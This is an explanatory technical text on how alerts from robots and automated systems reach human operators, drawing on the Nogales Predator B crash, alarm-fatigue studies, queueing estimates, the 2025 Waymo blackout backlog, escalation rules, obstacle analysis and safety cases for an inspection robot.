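The pilot had also been busy moving the show away from a boat's mast, which took up 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. People under that much pressure are unlikely to keep checking a number in a corner of the screen. For the inspection robot, a rule that the station must "show" a low battery should require a signal that attracts attention, because otherwise a battery reading that changes from 151 to 149 Wh would satisfy it.

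### One tone for every warning

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, lost engine power while patrolling the US border and crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reproduces part of the factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The pilot's console had frozen, so he switched to a second one, which a colleague had been using for the camera. On that console, the same lever adjusted the camera in one mode and controlled the engine's fuel in the other. The lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The pilot was in a hurry and skipped the checklist, which would have told him to match the levers on the two consoles before switching.

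The ground station sounded a warning when the engine stopped, but it used the same tone for every warning. A technician heard it and thought a satellite link had dropped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the aircraft's lost-link fallback, a climb to 15,000 feet followed by a set route, but the aircraft could not climb with its engine stopped.

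The technician's mistake is understandable because a link problem had delayed take-off that day, and FlightGlobal reported that the console had locked up 16 times in the previous four months. When one sound has several possible causes, people are likely to assume one they have met before. According to the factual report, the pilot should also have seen engine warnings on a display, but operators can miss text warnings if they aren't looking at the screen.

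A distinct tone might not have saved the aircraft. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the control station. The board still recommended visual and audible signals for critical faults, presented in order of urgency.

A U.S. Air Force report on a later MQ-9 accident describes a clearer signal. When the ground station lost its uplink to the aircraft, the crew heard a loud beep, saw a red message naming the lost uplink, and saw the camera picture change from daylight to infrared.

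### Sound, light and text

Sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but most people can remember the meanings of only a few tones. A light can show which robot has a problem and how urgent the problem is, if the operator can see the light. Text can explain the problem but takes longer to understand. A control station can use all three, with sound to attract attention, colour to show urgency and text to explain the problem.

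IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, applies this approach to three priority levels. High-priority alarms have a flashing red light, medium ones a flashing yellow light, and low ones a steady light in cyan or yellow. The number of sound pulses also differs between levels. A similar scheme for the inspection robot could look like this:

| Priority | Example | Signal |
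|---|---|---|
| High | The robot has stopped on a railway crossing | Repeating alarm, flashing red light, text |
| Medium | The battery is low in the tank yard, and the robot will start back in six minutes | Short tone, flashing yellow light, text |
| Low | A pallet blocks an ordinary corridor | Steady yellow light, text |

A fault's priority depends on the likely harm and the time left to prevent it. For example, a blocked path is a minor problem in a corridor but an emergency on a crossing.

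### What people understood from a robot's signals

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* describes two signalling schemes, lights alone and a talking humanoid. Each covered five messages: the robot was idle, was requesting attention, was about to turn left, had an internal error, or had met an obstacle.

Online participants watched videos lasting 5 to 20 seconds in random order. In the museum, groups of 5 to 30 visitors watched the real robot while an experimenter controlled it by hand. After each message, people chose its meaning from six options and rated how hard it was to understand. On average, they got 65% right online and 35% in the museum. The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended meaning.

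| Message | Speech and gestures | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Internal error | 91% | 77% |
| Obstacle, if people chose "error" | 54% | 77% |

The last row should be read with care because the six options didn't include a blocked path, so the researchers counted "an error occurred" as the right answer. Lights did well on that measure, but the red pulse for obstacles was much the same as the one for internal errors. People could tell that something was wrong, but not whether to move a pallet or call a technician. The humanoid announced the blockage aloud, so some of those who didn't choose "error" may have understood the problem. Without speech, only 28% chose "error", and some people took the gestures for a request for attention.

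The study can't show whether people would have noticed the signals during other work, since participants knew a message was coming. They also watched one robot at a time, whereas an operator in a control room may have a dozen on the screen. But the result for the red pulse probably applies there too, because an operator still couldn't tell two faults apart if they had the same signal.

### What a useful notice contains

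A notice should tell the operator what has failed, how serious it is, how much time remains and what the robot will do next. These points correspond roughly to the three levels of situational awareness that Agrawal and colleagues use: perceiving the situation, understanding it, and projecting how it could develop. A message such as "Battery fault 21" supports only the first level. The inspection robot could send this instead:

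> Robot 3 in the tank yard is low on battery. It has 150 Wh left and needs about 75 Wh to reach the charger. It will start back at 14:26 unless you tell it to wait.

The notice gives a clock time because "in six minutes" would be wrong if the link delayed the message or the operator read it late. It also describes what will happen if the operator does nothing, so they can decide whether to leave another task. The notice should also include any gaps in the robot's data, such as "position unknown since 14:12".

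### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms respond to them less, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors at 77 intensive-care beds. Most were silent, but each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they checked, 88.8% were false.

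An alarm can also be correct but needless, for example when a patient's pulse rises briefly and recovers. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. No action was required for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward. The nurses took longer to respond when they had heard more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

But a larger study by the same group, published in 2017, did not find this link. Only 50 of its 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, required action. Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift. Nurses reached patients in about one minute when the alarm was for a life-threatening heart rhythm, and in about ten minutes for other alarms. The slow responses may therefore reflect tiredness and sensible choices about urgency as well as alarm fatigue. Robot designers who remove needless alerts may still see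 slow responses if operators' shifts are too long.

For process plants such as refineries, the widely used standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 puts the manageable maximum at about two in ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes count as a flood. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

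If each inspection robot raised one alert every two hours, an operator could supervise twelve of them without exceeding the acceptable average. But if all twelve used the same access point and it failed, the operator would get twelve lost-link alerts within seconds, enough to count as a flood. A plant therefore has to check the alert rate in its busiest ten minutes as well as its daily average.

### How to interrupt the operator less often

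A rule that the robot must "always notify" sets no limit on the number of alerts, but an operator can attend to only a few at a time. The specification can reduce this conflict by requiring the system to list every contingency on the screen but sound an alert only for those that need a prompt response. Designers can then group, prioritize and suppress the audible alerts to limit interruptions.

Grouping combines related alerts into one, such as "12 robots lost, shared fault likely", but the combined alert can hide a robot that needs urgent help. If eleven of the robots are parked and one has stopped on a railway crossing, the operator may call the network team before dealing with the robot on the crossing. The station should list that robot separately, at the top.

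Priorities let an operator deal with the most urgent alert first, but they can be wrong. The priority of the blue errors at Docklands was reasonable for a single drone but misleading for the swarm. Priorities also stop helping if engineers mark every alert as high priority to be safe, because the operator then has to guess which is most urgent. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

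Suppression hides alerts that follow from a cause the operator already knows about. Suppose steam blinds the inspection robot's scanner, so the robot also reports a blocked path and an uncertain position. The operator needs only the scanner alert. But suppression can also hide an unrelated fault with the same symptoms. A pallet might really be blocking the path, and nobody would learn of it until the steam cleared. Suppression should end after a set time or as soon as the known cause has gone, and the hidden alerts should stay in the list.

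The same caution applies to planned work. If technicians switch off an access point for an hour, the plant can silence lost-link alarms from that area. But if a robot falls down a stairwell there during that hour, its lost-link alarm will be silenced too. It is safer to keep robots out of the area until the work is finished.

### When operators share a queue

Even an operator who notices every alert can handle only one at a time. When several operators look after a fleet, unanswered requests form a queue. Suppose three operators share the requests from all the plant's robots and take an average of two minutes on each, so that together they can handle 90 an hour. The table uses a standard queueing formula (M/M/3), which assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution.

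| Requests per hour | Operators' time in use | Mean wait | Requests that wait more than 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | About 5 seconds | Practically none |
| 60 | 67% | 53 seconds | 2% |
| 80 | 89% | Nearly 5 minutes | 29% |
| 120 | Over capacity | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

At 80 requests an hour, the operators still have 11% of their time free, but requests arrive unevenly, and a few close together start a backlog that the operators have little spare time to clear. In 29% of cases, a robot in the tank yard that starts its fallback after six minutes would leave before anyone had opened its request, even though every message had arrived.

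At 120 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 30 every hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits about 20 minutes, and one that arrives at the end of the second waits about 40.

When operators are near capacity, small improvements shorten waits considerably. At 80 requests an hour, adding a fourth operator would reduce the mean wait from nearly five minutes to 34 seconds. If a clearer notice instead cut the average handling time from two minutes to 90 seconds, the mean wait with three operators would be 40 seconds.

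The formula's weakest assumption is that requests are independent. Robots in the same plant share corridors, networks and power supplies, so one event can trigger requests from many of them at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses.

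Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights were out by noon. At about 17:00, requests from its cars began to rise far above normal, and cars waiting for an answer stood still at some junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 17:55.

A total of 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops for heavy traffic and other causes, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a remote worker.

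In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They advise the cars but don't drive them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in the Philippines and half in the United States. That ratio can be enough on a normal day, but if 400 cars in one city requested help at once and each request took two minutes, all 70 agents would need about 12 minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other cities.

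The city's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

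Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars. The city documented at least four cases of first responders moving stalled driverless vehicles, and believes its staff were too busy to record them all. The commission was gathering these accounts to write rules, not to determine what caused the stoppages, and both Waymo and the city have an interest in what those rules require.

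Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this: the cars sent help requests as designed, but the staff answering them were overloaded. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

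Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Answering requests in order of arrival doesn't account for this. If the car at the back of a line sends its request first, it can't use permission to go until the car at the front has moved.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Such an alert could have helped that evening, because almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut so that its cars send fewer requests there. This is a form of suppression and carries the same kind of risk. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions at the time, and a car that sends fewer requests has to recognise the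 officers without help.

### Passing an alert to someone else

Escalation means passing an unanswered alert to another person or making it more urgent. Hospitals use it when a nurse is away from a patient's bed. In IEC 60601-1-8, a distributed alarm system sends alarms from the bedside monitor to equipment elsewhere, such as a nurse's phone. Unlike a system that only passes on information, one that staff may rely on has to detect a failed delivery and raise an alarm about it.

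The standard's 2020 amendment also covers systems that collect a human response. A nurse can accept responsibility for an alarm or reject it. If the nurse rejects it or doesn't respond in time, the system can redirect the alarm to a colleague. Rejecting the alarm lets a nurse who is busy with another patient pass it on without waiting for the time limit.

Accepting responsibility is also a stronger commitment than pressing a button to silence a sound. The inspection robot's operators could work under a similar rule:

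> The station shall send each request for a decision to one named operator. If that operator rejects the request or has not accepted it within two minutes, the station shall send it to the shift supervisor. Both screens shall show who has accepted it. If nobody has accepted it within six minutes, the robot shall begin its fallback.

The rule assigns each alert to one operator at a time because two people who receive the same alert may each assume the other is dealing with it. The time limits for escalating an alert have to run out before the robot's own time limits do. If the station waited seven minutes before contacting the supervisor, the robot would already be heading to the charger.

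If two people each accept a request in time in 90% of cases, independently of each other, at least one of them will do so in 99%. The San Francisco hotline shows how that independence can fail. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers to first responders. A supervisor who helps the operators during busy periods would also be unavailable during such a surge.

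Escalation can't make up for a shortage of operators either. With three operators and 30 requests an hour, about 1% of requests would still be waiting after two minutes, so the supervisor would get one every two or three hours. At 80 requests an hour, 57% would still be waiting. The supervisor would receive about 46 an hour but could handle only 30 at two minutes each.

The station should therefore also alert the supervisor when the queue gets too long. The supervisor can then call in more staff or reduce the number of requests by sending some robots to park, as Waymo did with its cars that evening.

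## Testing the whole chain and arguing that it is reliable

To find out how often an operator will learn of a low battery in time, a plant's engineers have to list the ways an alert can fail and test how often each one happens. They have to do this even if the plant's thresholds, timeouts and staffing levels are sensible.

### Starting from the ways an alert can fail

Obstacle analysis lists the ways a goal could fail by negating the goal and looking for anything that could make the negation true. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed it in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) because people tend to write goals that are too ideal. In one of their examples, a control system should issue an alarm whenever a condition is abnormal, but missing data, a broken device or sabotage can prevent this.

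They define an obstacle as a condition that passes two tests:

- Together with what engineers know about the world, it implies that the goal fails.
- It is consistent with that knowledge, so it could really happen.

The second test removes impossible cases. Suppose a device must raise an alarm whenever it is running with low pressure. Low pressure during start-up is not an obstacle to this goal if the device can't be starting up and running at the same time.

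For the inspection robot, the goal could be the earlier requirement that the operator knows about the low battery within 60 seconds of the charge falling below 100 Wh. The negation is that the charge falls below 100 Wh and the operator still doesn't know 60 seconds later. This is too broad to test, so the engineers break it down by the steps of the notification chain, then look for causes they can produce on purpose.

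| Obstacle | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't detect the low charge within 3 s | The gauge has stuck at 300 Wh | Feed the software a constant reading while the battery drains |
| It detects the low charge but doesn't send a notice within 10 s | The processor is too busy | Overload the processor and time the notice |
| It sends a notice, but the station doesn't receive one within 5 s | A steel tank blocks the radio | Park the robot behind the tank and trigger the alert |
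| The station receives a notice but doesn't display it within 2 s | The station's alert program has frozen | Freeze the program and send a notice |
| The station displays the notice, but the operator doesn't read it within 40 s | The operator is busy with another robot | Trigger unannounced alerts during normal shifts |

The time limits add up to 60 seconds, so if none of the five obstacles occurs, the operator knows in time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call such a set of obstacles complete.

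A complete list of causes is much harder to write. One of their examples, based on a real aircraft incident, concerns software that allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning. On a runway, the wheels might not turn because they are not extended, are blocked, or are aquaplaning. This list is complete only if the engineers know that nothing else can keep the wheels from turning.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies obstacle analysis to failures that have already happened. When software fails to detect a pedestrian, the method distinguishes failures caused by bad weather from those caused by the pedestrian being too small to detect, such as a child, because they need different remedies. The plant can do the same by adding a row to its table whenever an alert fails for a new reason.

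Engineers can then prevent an obstacle to a goal, make it rarer or limit its effects. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method also lets them weaken a goal that is too ideal. The acknowledge-or-fall-back rule does this by accepting a timely fallback in place of an acknowledgement.

### How often the operator learns of the problem

Probabilities show which obstacles matter most. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) extends obstacle analysis to estimate how likely obstacles are and how severe their consequences would be. The table applies a simple version of this method to 10,000 low-battery events. The delivery figure of 0.978 comes from the earlier calculation with five copies and occasional outages, and the other figures are assumptions.

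| Step | Chance that it works in time | Events still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.98 | 9,800 |
| Send | 0.999 | 9,790 |
| Deliver | 0.978 | 9,575 |
| Present | 0.995 | 9,527 |
| Notice | 0.90 | 8,574 |

In about 86% of cases, the operator learns of the problem in time, although four of the five steps each work at least 97.8% of the time.

Suppose the robot has a fallback that works 99% of the time when the software has detected the low battery. Of the 9,800 detected events, the operator misses 1,226, and the fallback fails in about 12 of those. In the other 200 events, the software detects nothing, so it sends no notice and starts no timer for the fallback. In total, neither the operator nor the fallback responds in about 212 events, or 2.1%, and 200 of those are missed detections.

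The best improvement therefore depends on what the plant wants to achieve:

| Change | Operator informed | Neither operator nor fallback responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 2.1% |
| Operator notices 99% instead of 90% | 94% | 2.0% |
| Software detects 99% instead of 98% | 87% | 1.1% |

Better screens and more staff would keep the operator much better informed but would hardly reduce the number of events that get no response. A second way of detecting a low battery, such as the patrol timer that guards against a stuck gauge, would reduce that number more.

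### When one fault breaks several steps

Multiplying the five figures gives the correct result if engineers measured each step only in cases where all the earlier steps had worked. If they tested each part separately, multiplying is valid only if the parts fail independently. The fallback calculation is likewise valid only if the fallback and the alert fail independently.

A common-cause failure, such as a flat battery, violates the assumption that parts fail independently, because one event disables several parts at once. A frozen processor can stop both the notice to the operator and the fallback.

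Suppose a frozen processor causes every failure to send a notice and also stops the fallback. The send step still works 99.9% of the time and the fallback 99%, so separate tests would give the same figures as before. But the operator and the fallback would both fail to respond to about 21 in 10,000 detected events, up from about 12.

Backup links have the same weakness. If each of two links is out for 2% of alerts and a tenth of those outages come from a shared cause, such as a power cut at the mast, both are out for about 0.23% of alerts. That is nearly six times the earlier figure for independent links.

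Engineers can look for shared causes by checking which causes appear in several rows of the obstacle table. "Battery shuts down" belongs in at least the first two rows, and a shutdown also stops any fallback that needs the motors. A small separate battery for the alert radio and a watchdog that applies the brakes would reduce this dependence. The engineers should then test both by disconnecting the main battery during a patrol.

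### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every possible behaviour of a model follows a rule | Anything the model leaves out |
| Fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose | How the real system responds to a chosen fault | Faults that nobody thought to cause |
| Field trials | How often the chain works under real conditions | Rare events |
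| Run-time monitoring, which checks a rule during normal use | Whether the system followed the rule | Events that left no record |

Model checking suits rules about software because it can examine rare sequences of events that a tester might never try. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides sentence templates that software turns into properties for a model checker. One template requires a given event to follow a trigger within a deadline. The paper applies this template to a gas-detecting robot that must record an obstacle's location within one time unit. The inspection robot's engineers could use it to check that a notice follows the low-battery flag within ten seconds.

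But the result applies only to the model. If the model's battery gauge is always accurate, the check doesn't cover what happens when the real gauge sticks.

### The nuclear inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* verifies the controller of its hypothetical nuclear robot with RoboChart and PRISM. RoboChart models control software as states and the transitions between them, and the model checker FDR checks the model. PRISM calculates probabilities.

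The RoboChart work lists eight properties. One requires the robot to end its mission as soon as its charge falls below a threshold, and another requires it to ignore the operator's commands in its slow and emergency modes. The published results for the safety controller cover 209 states and show that it never gets stuck and that its inputs fully determine its behaviour. The robot is supposed to raise alerts in its slow mode, but none of the eight properties concerns whether an alert reaches anyone.

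The PRISM model adds probabilities. After each successful move, the robot has a 2% chance of finding critical radiation and an 8% chance of a warning level. Each move also carries a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone. These figures are assumptions, and the model contains no communication link, so it can't be used to estimate how often a person would learn of a problem.

The model doesn't test the battery rule either. The robot starts with a full battery, uses at most 20% of its capacity on each move and needs four moves to finish. It has at least 40% left before the last move, so the rule to abort below 30% never applies. To test that rule, a developer has to start the robot with less charge or give it a longer route.

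One PRISM formula also differs from its description, which says that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode. The formula requires that the robot is certain to encounter such radiation at some point while in slow mode. A robot that never encounters such radiation would satisfy the description but violate the formula.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues had similar trouble with their software copilot. They ran 50 queries across two scenarios and list nine mistakes found through verification and simulation. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation into the model checker's language, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the operator's expected behaviour. A wrongly declared variable made the checker accept properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by including a property they know is false and making sure the checker rejects it.

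### The emergency-alert robot

*From Companion to Guardian* tested the actual program that controls alerts on its four-legged home robot. When the program receives signs of a possible emergency, the robot asks whether the person is okay and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer. Further signs can shorten the wait to 40 or 20 seconds but never lengthen it. If nobody answers, the robot enters emergency mode and the program starts its alerts.

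The researchers ran 21 setups five times each, feeding the program prepared events such as a fall followed by closed eyes. All 105 automated trials gave the expected result. In the trials that measured the timer, emergency mode began less than a millisecond late on average.

In another 25 trials, one researcher acted out five situations in front of a camera, five times each. These are the average times from the first sign to emergency mode:

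| Situation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Fall only | 60.00 s |
| Closed eyes only | 60.00 s |
| Lying down only | 60.00 s |
| Fall, then closed eyes | 45.78 s |
| Fall, then lying down | 26.86 s |

This is good evidence that the timer works, but it covers only part of the notification chain. The clock started when the program received the first sign, so the times leave out the delay before the camera software recognised a fall. The clock stopped when emergency mode began, and the researchers didn't measure whether or when text messages and emails arrived.

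The logged trials did not include a failed alert channel either, so they don't show whether the robot's own response continues when a message fails. A fault-injection test could disconnect the internet during an emergency, then check that the local alarm still sounds and the program records the failed message. Another test could slow the email server's responses, because a program may handle an immediate error correctly but wait too long for a slow reply.

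The number of trials also limits what they can show about reliability. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 25 trials, this limit is about 12%, and it applies only if the trials are a random sample of real emergencies. Supporting the assumption that the inspection robot's fallback works 99% of the time would take about 300 trials without a failure.

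### Testing parts that are rarely used

Some parts of the chain have nothing to do until there is an alert. If the buzzer in the control room breaks, nobody may notice until an alert needs it. Average unavailability is the share of time during which such a part is broken. For a part that engineers test regularly, it is approximately:

average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The approximation works if failures are rare, each test finds any failure and repairs are quick.

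Suppose the buzzer fails on average once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. With a test every 30 days, its average unavailability is 0.2 × (30 ÷ 365) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.8%. This is more than the 0.5% allowed for the whole presentation step in the earlier calculation. The plant would have to test the buzzer at least every 18 days to stay within that limit, and more often if other parts of the display can fail too. Weekly tests would reduce the buzzer's unavailability to about 0.2%.

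A test also has to cover enough of the chain. Pressing a test button on the buzzer doesn't show that a notice from the robot would set it off. A better test is to raise the low-battery threshold above the robot's current charge, so that the software starts a real alert. This covers every step except the gauge, which must be checked against a separate meter. The technician must restore the threshold afterwards, because leaving it too high would be a new fault.

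### What a log with missing messages can prove

Run-time monitoring can check every real alert, but a monitor in the control room depends on records sent over the link. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor can miss a violation, or report one that never happened, if it treats an incomplete log as complete.

*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) examines which conclusions remain valid when a link loses, corrupts, repeats or reorders records. A rule is immune to one of these problems if the problem never changes the monitor's verdict. For example, if the rule is that the robot sends a notice at some point, reordering the records can't change the verdict, but losing the record of the notice can.

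The monitor can reach a correct verdict even when the link loses records. If the link can't corrupt or invent records, a received record proves that the event happened, but the monitor can't conclude anything from a missing one.

Suppose the inspection robot sends the station one record when its low-battery flag comes on and another when it sends a notice. Both records carry the event's number and the time on the robot's clock. The station can then check the ten-second rule:

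| Records at the station | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Flag, and a notice within 10 s | The robot followed the rule |
| Flag only | Unknown, because the link may have lost the record of the notice |
| Notice only | Unknown, because the time of the flag is missing |
| Neither | Unknown, because there may have been no event or the link may have lost both records |

A record that seems lost may only be late. Kauffman and colleagues mention that data from a Mars rover arrive out of order and that some low-priority messages can take days to arrive. The station should therefore wait to give a verdict until the robot returns and uploads its own log.

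More information from the robot can remove some of the doubt. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), the parts of a system also report when they have done nothing for a while. If the inspection robot reports that no flag came on between 14:00 and 14:05, the station can conclude that there was no low-battery alert in that time, which it could not conclude from silence alone.

Missing records also make it harder to measure how often alerts arrive on time. Suppose the robot numbers its alerts, and out of 1,000, 940 arrived on time, 10 arrived late and 50 have incomplete records. The true share that arrived on time is between 94% and 99%. If the plant ignored the 50 unknown cases, it would calculate 98.9%. That is probably too high, because records tend to go missing when the link is bad, which is also when alerts are more likely to be late.

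### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Yan and colleagues describe a common way of drawing one, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions have their own symbol, so a reviewer can see which claims depend on them.

For the inspection robot, the main claim could be that a low battery leads to a timely response from the operator or the fallback in at least 97.8% of cases. Model checking can support the part of this claim about the software's timer, but it can't prove that the radio will work next winter or that the operator will be looking at the screen.

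The copilot proof by Bhattacharyya and colleagues depends on the pilot answering every alert, but they acknowledge that engineers can't really place requirements on a person. They suggest using a simulator with a human operator to check what the proof expects of the pilot. The interface can also enforce some of these expectations, for example by greying out a command when the pilot shouldn't use it.

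The plant's safety case could list its assumptions with a check for each:

| Assumption | Check in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects 98% of low batteries in time | Compare the gauge with a separate meter | Replace the gauge or raise the warning level |
| The link delivers 97.8% of notices in time | Send test notices from every part of the patrol | Keep the robot out of areas with poor coverage |
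| The operator notices 90% of displayed notices in time | Trigger unannounced test alerts | Give each operator fewer robots |
| The fallback works 99% of the time after detection | Withhold the acknowledgement during test patrols | Suspend patrols until engineers find the cause |

The checks need enough data to detect a change. Suppose a supervisor triggers 20 test alerts a month and reviews the assumption if the operator notices fewer than 15. If the true rate fell from 90% to 80%, this rule would detect the drop in only about one month in five. If the supervisor instead combined six months of results and reviewed the assumption when the operator noticed 100 or fewer of the 120 alerts, the rule would detect the drop about 85% of the time.

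*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a framework that reopens a claim when a monitored assumption fails. The framework would also give claims a confidence score and reopen any that fell below a limit such as 0.95. Until such tools exist, the plant can name a person to review each assumption and restrict the robot's patrols when the evidence no longer supports an assumption.
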